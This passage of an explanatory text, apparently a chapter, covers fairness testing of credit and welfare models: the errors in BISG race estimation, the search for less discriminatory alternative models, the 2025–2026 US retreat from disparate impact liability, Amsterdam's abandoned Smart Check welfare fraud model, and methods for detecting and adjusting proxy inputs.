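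|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the group living in this neighbourhood, per 100,000 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Estimated probability | 91% | 9% |

If the same applicant lived among 500 Black and 3,500 white residents, the estimate would be 32%. Multiplying the surname figure by the neighbourhood's racial mix (75% Black in the first case) would count each group's national size twice, because the surname figure already reflects it.

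The formula assumes that once a person's race is known, their surname gives no further information about where they live. It also treats applicants as a random sample of their neighbours, which they often are not. If white residents of a mixed neighbourhood are more likely to apply for mortgages than their Black neighbours, the white share of applicants will be higher than the white share in the census.

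Regulators have relied on these estimates in large cases. In 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department used them to obtain $98 million from Ally, a car-loan company, over interest-rate mark-ups that dealers added to its loans.

### How errors in the estimates distort the gap

Mortgage records include the race that applicants reported, so they can be used to check estimates of race. Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane of Charles River Associates made this comparison in *Fair Lending: Implications for the Indirect Auto Finance Market*, a 2014 study for a lenders' trade association. When they counted people as Black only if the estimated probability was at least 80%, they identified fewer than a quarter of the Black applicants. When they added up everyone's probabilities, they overestimated the number by 41%. The trade association was fighting the CFPB over car loans at the time, but the comparison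 with reported race is a fair test.

The errors also follow a pattern. Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, compared BISG estimates with the race that voters had reported when they registered. The method was most likely to misclassify minority voters as white if they lived in wealthy, highly educated areas. In a credit model, these are often the applicants with the best scores, so misclassifying them changes the measured gap between groups as well as the number of people in each.

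A lender can use the estimates either to assign each person to a group when the probability passes a cut-off, or to count each person partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities. For example, two neighbourhoods might have 100 applicants each, one 80% Black and the other 80% white, with estimates that are exactly right on average. In the first row below, the lender approves 60% of Black and 80% of white applicants wherever they live. In the second, it approves 60% of all applicants in the mostly Black neighbourhood and 80% in the mostly white one.

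| What approval depends on | True gap (points) | Gap with an 80% cut-off | Gap with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 20 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Neighbourhood only | 12 | 20 | 12 |

The cut-off method treats everyone in a neighbourhood as belonging to its majority group. It therefore underestimates the racial gap when outcomes depend on race, and overestimates it when they depend on neighbourhood. The probability method is accurate when outcomes depend on neighbourhood, but it gives Black and white applicants with the same surname and address the same probability, so it cannot detect a difference between them.

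Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues (2019) derived this second error in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. For any group,

estimated approval rate − true approval rate = −C / (the group's share of applicants)

where C is the average covariance between approval and membership of the group among people with the same estimate. In the first row of the table, C is −0.032 for Black applicants, who are half of the total, so the estimate of their approval rate is 6.4 points too high. The equivalent error for white applicants is 6.4 points in the other direction, which is how a gap of 20 points shrinks to 7.2.

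Chen and colleagues also tried both methods on real mortgage applications, using only location to estimate race. The cut-off method generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off, while the probability method tended to understate it. A lender that finds no gap with the probability method may therefore still have one, and a large gap that a regulator finds with the cut-off method may partly reflect segregation.

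### Gaps that remain when race is left out

Studies of mortgages avoid this problem because the researchers know the borrowers' race. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared a traditional default model with a machine learning model on US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. Neither model used race. The machine learning model predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to have a lower predicted risk under the new model. In a simulated credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

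A flexible model could have this effect by inferring a borrower's race from the other inputs, which is called triangulation. It could also have it simply by fitting a more accurate curve. For example, suppose equal numbers of borrowers have low, middle and high credit scores.

| Credit score | True default risk | Straight-line model | Flexible model | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
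| Low | 15% | 14% | 15% | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Middle | 6% | 8% | 6% | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| High | 3% | 2% | 3% | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Group membership makes no difference to risk here once the score is known, so neither model has a proxy effect. Even so, the flexible model lowers the predicted risk of half of A but only a sixth of B. The gap between the groups' average predicted risks grows from 2 points under the straight-line model to 3 under the flexible one, which matches the true gap. The straight-line model overestimated risk for people with middling scores, most of whom belong to A, and underestimated it for people with the lowest scores, most of whom belong to B.

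Fuster and colleagues compared models with and without race to separate the two explanations, and attributed most of the change in their data to flexibility. A regulatory ban on proxies targets triangulation, so it would do little about a gap that comes from measuring the effect of a legitimate input more precisely.

Default risk does not explain every gap. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues (2022) studied mortgages that government-backed companies or agencies insure against default. Lenders bear little of the risk on these loans, so after the official charges for risk, any remaining differences in interest rates should not reflect the chance of default. Yet Black and Latino borrowers paid more than white borrowers of equivalent risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. On one major type of loan, the gaps were similar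 at online lenders that price by algorithm and at other lenders. A possible reason is that a pricing model can identify borrowers who are unlikely to shop around, a trait unrelated to creditworthiness.

Fair lending law has traditionally examined the inputs to a decision. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Talia Gillis used mortgage data to simulate a lender that prices loans by algorithm, and tried the main ways of controlling those inputs.

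Leaving out race did not guarantee that the algorithm ignored it, since other inputs could predict it. Leaving out proxies as well was difficult because information about race is spread across many inputs, each of which may look harmless alone. The remaining option is to allow only approved inputs. But the traditional inputs on such a list already differ between groups, and a short list excludes newer data that could identify good borrowers among people without a conventional credit history. Gillis also found that adding a protected attribute can sometimes reduce the gap between groups.

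She concludes that regulators should test a model's outcomes for comparable borrowers. That requires deciding which borrowers count as comparable and, for most loans, estimating their race.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Testing becomes useful when the lender has a better model to switch to. In credit, a model that would serve the business as well with less disparity is usually called a less discriminatory alternative (LDA).

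The search begins with the lender's current or planned model. The lender measures how well the model predicts default on loans not used to fit it. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The lender then estimates applicants' race and divides the approval rate of the disadvantaged group by that of the comparison group.

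Next it builds alternatives. The oldest approach is to drop or replace one input at a time and check how both measures change. An automated search can refit the model thousands of times with different inputs and settings, or it can penalise the gap during fitting, using a weight λ like the one in Generali Lince and colleagues' formula. The penalty method uses estimated race to set the model's weights, but not to score applicants. The results might look like this invented example.

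| Model | AUC | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.780 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| One input dropped | 0.779 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Small λ | 0.778 | 59% | 47% | 0.80 |
| Large λ | 0.765 | 57% | 51% | 0.89 |

The lender has to decide how much accuracy it can give up. If it treats differences of up to 0.003 in AUC as unimportant, the third model is the best candidate. The lender should then test that model on new applications, because the search may have selected it because of features peculiar to one sample.

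Whether a lender adopts an alternative model can depend on how much accuracy it is willing to lose. Upstart, an online lender, agreed with two civil rights organisations to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. In its final report in March 2024, the firm identified an alternative that it considered viable, whose accuracy was within the margin of uncertainty of the original's. Upstart was unwilling to accept the loss of accuracy, and the two sides ended the project without agreeing on a standard.

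In January 2025, the CFPB reported on its examinations of credit-card and car lenders, some of which used models with more than a thousand inputs. Using freely available software, its examiners produced alternative models that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully with comparable predictive performance. The CFPB did not name the lenders or publish the size of the reductions.

Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can also prove that no less discriminatory linear model is available to a lender. It finds the smallest possible gap among linear models that meet a set standard of performance. If the gap in the lender's model is no larger, no such alternative exists for those data. On real consumer-finance datasets, they found that ordinary model building could produce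 avoidable disparities. The guarantee does not cover other types of model, so it is less useful to a lender with a more complex one.

Credit models already leave out protected attributes, so a lender cannot predict its own results from the reductions that Höltgen and Oliver reported after removing those attributes.

### How far a search can go

*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, 2024) describes, among other limits, an arithmetic limit on how accurate a model can be if it approves two groups at equal rates. Suppose that 80% of applicants belong to group A and 20% to group B, and that 90% of A and 80% of B would repay. A lender that approves exactly those who would repay has a 10-point gap in approval rates. To approve 90% of each group, it must also approve some applicants in B who would default. They make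 up 10% of B, or 2% of all applicants, so no model with equal approval rates can be more than 98% accurate in this example.

That limit rarely matters in practice, because real credit models have error rates far above 2%, and a lender can often exchange some errors for others that leave a smaller gap. Another limit is computational. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a fairer model at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find one quickly in every case. But they also show that simple searches with little computation often work well, so the result is a weak reason for lenders not to search for a fairer model.

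The statistical limit is harder to avoid. With hindsight, someone can almost always find a rule that would have treated a past set of applicants more equally, but that rule may not do so for the next set. Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall call this danger *D-Hacking* (2024), by analogy with researchers who try many analyses and publish the one that worked.

For example, suppose a lender tests 200 alternative models on 2,000 Black applicants, and all of the alternatives are in fact as unequal as the current model. Each one decides 10% of these applications differently from the current model. By chance alone, the measured Black approval rate under each alternative will typically differ from the current model's by about 0.7 percentage points. If these chance differences are independent, the best of the 200 will look almost 2 points better than the current model, but the improvement will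 disappear when new people apply. Errors in the race estimates add to the problem, because the search may select a model that helps people whom BISG classifies as Black rather than people who are Black.

Laufer and colleagues also warn against defining an alternative only by the lender's needs and the size of the gap. A lender that approves 40% of white and 36% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.90, better than any model in the table above. But it lends to fewer people in both groups than any of them.

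### Is it disparate treatment to choose a blind model by race?

Every model in that table gives the same score to a Black and a white applicant with identical files. But the lender chose one for its effect on Black applicants as a group, and that model turns down some white applicants whom the current model would have approved.

The argument for calling this disparate treatment is that if a lender adopts a rule to change the racial mix of its borrowers, race caused the outcome for applicants on whom the two models disagree, even though the rule does not use race as an input. *Ricci* offers some support, since New Haven discarded a neutral exam because of its racial results. The CFPB now similarly argues that lenders who fear disparate impact liability have to analyse their policies by race and may end up balancing outcomes by treating similar people differently, "the exact conduct the Equal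 Protection Clause forbids." That clause does not bind private lenders, so the constitutional objection is to the government's pressure on them. A rejected applicant would have to sue the lender under ECOA.

Those who think the choice is lawful can apply Pauline Kim's argument about college admissions to credit, and say that nobody has a right to the model that favours them. Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues go further in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). They argue that equally good models with different racial effects are common, so a lender that never looks for them imposes a disparity without a business reason, and the law should expect it to search.

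Some opponents of the CFPB's new rule added that credit, unlike college admission, is not zero-sum, because approving one applicant does not take a place from another. The claim holds for the second model in the table, which approves more Black applicants and just as large a share of white applicants, though not necessarily the same individuals. It holds less well for the two models that use λ, which approve a smaller share of white applicants.

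Separating the uses of race resolves part of the disagreement. Measuring a gap does not change anyone's loan. Dropping an input that adds almost nothing to accuracy is easy to defend, because the lender would have reason to drop it even if race were not at issue. Fitting a model with λ is harder to defend, because it can reward traits that have nothing to do with repayment, like long hair in Lipton and colleagues' hiring simulation.

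The new wording of Regulation B makes this last method even riskier. Its official commentary forbids neutral criteria that work as proxies when someone has "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The CFPB wrote this mainly to make clear that lenders still cannot use a neutral rule to hide deliberate discrimination. But "advantaging" could also cover a lender's decision to increase a weight because it helped Black applicants, a question no court has yet decided.

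### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The order could not repeal a statute or stop a private lawsuit, but it made a federal investigation much less likely, and the threat of one had been a main reason for lenders to test for disparate impact. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB reported in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

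The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself. Since the 1970s, the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit decisions. Its commentary applied the usual disparate impact standard to lenders, including the question of whether less disparate means could meet the business need equally well. That question was the regulation's basis for the search for alternatives. The CFPB published the new rule on 22 April 2026, after about 64,500 comments, most of them from opponents. The regulation now states that the act does not provide for the effects test, with the change effective 21 July 2026.

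The CFPB bases its argument on the text of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims about employment and housing partly because those laws contain phrases about the effects of an action, such as "otherwise make unavailable." ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and has no such phrase. The original rule was based on congressional reports from the 1970s, one of which stated that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices, as in *Griggs*.

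Opponents reply that the Fair Housing Act's provision on home loans and similar transactions has no language about effects either, yet the Supreme Court has read it as covering disparate impact. The CFPB answers that this provision is accompanied by an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, and that ECOA has nothing comparable. Both readings are arguable, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under ECOA, one in a decision later vacated, and two have assumed without deciding that such claims exist.

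Lenders had asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that an answer would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws that might require such checks. The rule therefore neither permits nor forbids this testing, though it removes one reason for it. Lenders still have a reason under federal law to look for intentional discrimination, because adopting a neutral input as a cover for race remains illegal.

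In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, also concluded that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination. On 7 August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices car dealers and many nonbank lenders, promised in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* to bring no more disparate impact claims of any kind. According to CBT News's *FTC ends disparate-impact discrimination claims, revises dealer compliance obligations* (2026), the vote was 2–0, and the FTC also modified the obligations of three car businesses that earlier cases had required to do statistical testing.

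The FTC also criticized methods of testing for disparities. It called BISG a "dodgy" method with "high error rates for racial minorities" and included the four-fifths rule among other suspect methods. The phrase about error rates comes from a 2024 letter by Senator Ted Cruz, not from an FTC measurement. Research on BISG supports the concern about individual classifications. It also shows that the probability method tends to understate gaps, so unreliable estimates alone are not a reason to think a reported disparity is too large.

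### Who can still sue a lender

Under federal law, mortgage lenders have the strongest remaining reason to test their models. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the CFPB's rule doesn't change the Supreme Court's reading of it. These lenders also know most applicants' race, so they can measure racial gaps without BISG. Card issuers and car lenders have lost more of the federal incentive, but a private plaintiff can still sue them under ECOA and ask a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Plaintiffs generally have five years to sue, so a model in use today could come before a court under a different administration.

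On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB over the rule in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that they challenge the removal of disparate impact, the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying, and the restrictions on loan programmes for disadvantaged groups. This is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If the plaintiffs win on disparate impact, the effects test could return, and a lender that had stopped testing its model would have no record of whether the model met it.

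The states supply a more immediate reason. The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York and Illinois, responded to the federal campaign with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate impact liability remains lawful and enforceable, that it applies to obtaining a loan, and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite state law. They also recommend that organisations collect data to check that their practices are fair.

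In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, after alleging that it had failed to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact. One of the disputed inputs was the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to set up a system for testing its models. A lender that does not test such models risks state action even if no federal agency asks for the results.

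New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block them in September 2026. Its lawyers called them "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the state is pushing lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A federal court now has before it the question of whether a lender may consider race when choosing a model that does not use race as an input.

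The association's argument is weakest against measurement and against dropping inputs that add nothing to a model, since neither requires a lender to favour anyone. It is stronger if a state expects lenders to keep adjusting a model until a gap closes. The FTC's policy does not override state law, but the agency warns that complying with state law may not protect a company from federal enforcement.

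## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model picked out applications for social assistance that might contain errors. The city left protected attributes and some proxies out of the model. It could still test the model for bias directly because it had records of applicants' nationality, age and sex, whereas most American lenders have to estimate applicants' race to run such tests. The city compared the model's errors across groups and changed the training data to even them out. When it tried the corrected model on live applications in 2023, the model's errors fell on different groups, and the city abandoned it.

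The city released its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their findings appear in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives more technical detail.

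### Inputs kept and dropped

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

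Earlier Dutch systems used protected attributes openly. The Fraud Scorecard, which Amsterdam and other cities once used, counted gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood as risk factors. A national algorithm for childcare benefits contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

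Smart Check left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes, because they can reveal ethnicity. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the remaining kinds of data: address and housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income. The model drew 15 inputs from these, including the number of addresses on file for the applicant.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, the designers first included year of birth in the model. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected that this was discriminatory, and the designers later removed year of birth and some other inputs. The council still called for an end to the project in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

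The model was an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate score for each input, so staff could see what had raised an applicant's total. An application went to investigators if its total was above 0.56. The city fitted the model to 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these as worth investigating, a label the city admitted was open to interpretation.

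### Four ways to count wrong flags

The city looked for remaining proxies indirectly, by comparing the model's results across groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
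| False positive share: share of all applicants who were flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model's inputs did not include nationality, so it could flag the groups at such different rates only because those inputs differed between them. Whether it was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to be flagged.

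The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The figures in the table imply that staff judged 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. Lowering the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7% would have met the city's standard, but the model would still have failed Hardt and colleagues' test of equalized odds, because a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

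### The first version and the caseworkers

In May 2022, the city's analysts examined the model's results on applications from the previous year. Investigators had rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

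The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The model was trained on the caseworkers' cases but was biased in the opposite direction. A plausible explanation is that the training data covered only people whom the city had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and a model fitted to the results would rate people with typically Dutch records as low risk. New York's bail data had a similar problem, since they showed outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released. Neither the city nor Lighthouse Reports tested this explanation for Amsterdam's model.

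### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city gave some past cases more weight than others when fitting it. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the remaining cases.

In the standard version of this method, each case gets the weight

(share of cases in the group × share of cases with the outcome) / share of cases with both

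The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated. Suppose 600 of 1,000 past cases were worth investigating.

| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 300 cases × 1.2 = 360 | 300 cases × 0.8 = 240 |
| Non-Western | 300 cases × 0.8 = 240 | 100 cases × 1.6 = 160 |

Before reweighting, 50% of the Western cases and 75% of the non-Western cases were worth investigating. After reweighting, the share was 60% for both groups. The builder needs the nationality of each person in the past cases to calculate the weights, but the finished model does not use nationality to score anyone.

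Reweighting removes the whole difference between the groups' recorded outcomes, including any part that legitimate inputs explain, so it can overcorrect. In the worked example with groups A and B, the flag truly adds 10 points of risk, but the blind model gives it 14.2 because of the proxy effect. Reweighting the data before fitting the blind model lowers the flag's weight to 8.9, which is too low and favours the group that has the flag more often.

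In Amsterdam, the method at first appeared to work. The gaps in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, almost disappeared. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained.

Reweighting also widened some gaps. Parents who cared for their children full-time were already more likely than other applicants to be flagged when they needed no investigation, and this difference grew. So did the difference between the false discovery rates of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is a little too strong. If groups differ in how often an investigation is warranted, an imperfect model cannot equalise the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the rate of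 missed cases at once. But it can sometimes narrow the gap in one of these rates without widening the gap in another.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected that a model that treated migrants fairly on average might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The live pilot

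The city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The pilot began in April 2023 according to the city's research website, or in June according to Lighthouse Reports, and ended that August. An enforcement officer checked each application the model flagged, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit.

| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
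| First model | Non-Dutch 30% more often, non-Western almost twice as often | Men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Men still more often |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch more often | Women 22% more often |

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. But the city says on its research website that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' account is better documented, because the organisation had the counts of right and wrong flags for each group.

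The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, an application with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving it. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

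The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Overshooting could account for the change in the nationality gap, but the city had not reweighted by sex, and the gap between men and women reversed too. Part of the reversal may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, that would be 80 men and 98 women, a difference of 18. If the model treated the sexes alike, chance would still typically produce a difference of about 13. A sample this small is not enough to establish that a 22% gap is real or that a model is fair.

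### Why the city stopped

The city's evaluation found the bias analysis inconclusive. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to refine it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

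Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this also meant choosing a biased process. De Zwart thought the city should never have profiled such a vulnerable group, and suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

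### Finding proxies among the inputs

The city's error rates were evidence that some of Smart Check's inputs carried information about nationality, but the city could not tell from them which ones. To find out, a builder can test how well each input predicts the protected attribute. One common score is the AUC, which measures how well the input separates members of the group from everyone else, from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfectly). The builder then drops the best predictor, and perhaps the next best.

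Testing inputs one at a time misses sets of inputs that act as a proxy together. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. Guessing a person's group from the answer would be right 60% of the time, so the question looks like a weak proxy. Smart Check used 15 inputs, and with 15 such questions, guessing from the majority of the answers would be right 79% of the time if the answers were unrelated within each group. A builder who removed only inputs that were strong proxies on their own would keep all 15.

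For this reason, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of proxies by training a separate model to predict the protected attribute from all the inputs at once. That model's AUC shows how much information about the attribute remains after each removal.

Average measures have another weakness, because an input may reveal group membership only for a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for this problem. Sharma works at the online lender Upstart but writes in a personal capacity. The test divides an input's values into ranges, finds the range where the group's share is highest, and calls the input a proxy if that share reaches a threshold T:

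T = B·π / (1 − π + B·π)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is how many times more common a value in that range must be among members than among non-members. With B set at 19, the threshold is 83% for a group that makes up 20% of the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% for every group would make proxies for small groups very hard to detect.

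Sharma tried the test on 10,000 artificial records. The group's share rose gradually with the value of the first input, while for the second input the group was concentrated in a narrow range in the middle. When the link was set to the same high strength for both, the group's highest share was 89% for the first input and 86% for the second, so both counted as proxies. The first input had an AUC of 0.94 and a correlation with group membership of 0.62, compared with 0.52 and 0.02 for the second. A builder who ranked these inputs by AUC or correlation would have kept the second one in the model.

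### Dropping an input or adjusting it

The simplest response to finding a proxy is to drop it, but in the worked example, dropping the flag raised the blind model's error from 20.8 to 69.

Instead of dropping the flag, the builder can subtract the part of it that group membership explains, which loses less accuracy. The flag appears on 20% of records in A and 60% in B, so the builder subtracts 0.2 from the flag for everyone in A and 0.6 for everyone in B. The adjusted flag shows only how a person compares with their own group. A linear model fitted on it predicts 17% for members of A without the flag and 27% for those with it. The corresponding predictions for B are 13% and 23%. Both groups average 19%, as they do when the builder drops the flag, but the error is 49 instead of 69 because the model still separates riskier people from safer ones within each group.

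This adjustment requires the builder to know every new person's group, and it gives people with identical records different scores if they belong to different groups. It can also fail completely with a flexible model, because the adjusted flag reveals each person's group. The flag is −0.2 or 0.8 for members of A and −0.6 or 0.4 for members of B.

Sharma's method avoids the first drawback by predicting the correction from a person's other inputs:

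adjusted input = original input + g(other inputs)

The builder fits g so that no range of the adjusted input contains too large a share of the group, and penalizes large corrections. The builder needs the protected attribute for past cases to fit g, but can apply g to new people without it.

In Sharma's simulations, every input that had counted as a proxy passed the test after adjustment. When the input was a strong predictor of the outcome, keeping it unchanged raised the model's AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 compared with dropping it. The adjusted input kept 68% to 90% of that gain.

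Sharma also used census data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000. In these data, little schooling was a proxy for belonging to the census category "some other race", which made up about 12% of the sample but at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma. The threshold for counting as a proxy was 28%, because Sharma set B at only 3 for this illustration.

| Version of the schooling input | Highest share of the group in any range | Gain in AUC over dropping the input |
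|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Small adjustment | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Larger adjustment | 16.1% | 0.0079 |

The small adjustment kept 89% of the gain and brought the input below the threshold. Adding random noise had a similar effect on the group's share but removed most of the information about income. Even dropping schooling altogether lowered the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887.

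The method does not deal with sets of inputs that together act as a proxy. It depends on them, because g can correct the input only if the other inputs jointly carry information about the group, and a model that receives those inputs can still use that information. The correction also depends on how much a person's other inputs resemble the group's, so two people with the same schooling can receive different adjusted values.

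### Proxies combined with biased labels

Removing proxies matters most when the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose 60% of people in each of two equal groups qualify for a benefit, but officials wrongly recorded half of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. The records then show that 60% of A and 30% of B qualify. If a blind model's inputs contain no information about the group, it will predict 45% for everyone, so both groups share the error. If the inputs completely identify the group, the model will predict the recorded rate for each group, and the whole error falls on B.

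Ceccon and colleagues studied this combination in seven public datasets, five of tabular data and two of medical images. They damaged the training data in three ways. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records, changed some or all of its favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, and either strengthened the proxies by adding an artificial input or weakened them by dropping the best predictors of the protected attribute. They trained each model ten times and tested it on unaltered data.

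Underrepresentation caused less discrimination than expected from the literature, while label bias combined with proxies could do much more harm. For a project like Smart Check, collecting more cases from a minority may therefore help less than checking how staff labelled the existing ones.

However, the result depends on the data. A model can do without a group's records if its inputs predict the outcome the same way for everyone, which was not true of the test scores in the college example. The unchanged test data may also contain errors. One of the datasets, COMPAS, records rearrests, and policing affects who is rearrested.

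### Sensitive data under Article 9

All of these methods require the protected attribute for at least some past cases. A builder who doesn't know anyone's ethnicity can drop postcodes on the suspicion that they predict it, but cannot measure whether the remaining inputs do too or whether the finished model treats ethnic groups differently. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity.

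Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these categories cover race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that identify someone. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, but other data protection rules still apply to them.

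Amsterdam could therefore test for bias by nationality more easily than by ethnicity. The city also had data on country of birth. But neither nationality nor country of birth would reveal the ethnicity of a Dutch citizen born in Amsterdam to Moroccan parents, so a model could have been biased against such people without the city's tests detecting it.

Sometimes a statistics office can supply the missing data. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that tests public algorithms, used data from Statistics Netherlands to examine whether checks on student grants were biased by migration background, including through proxies.

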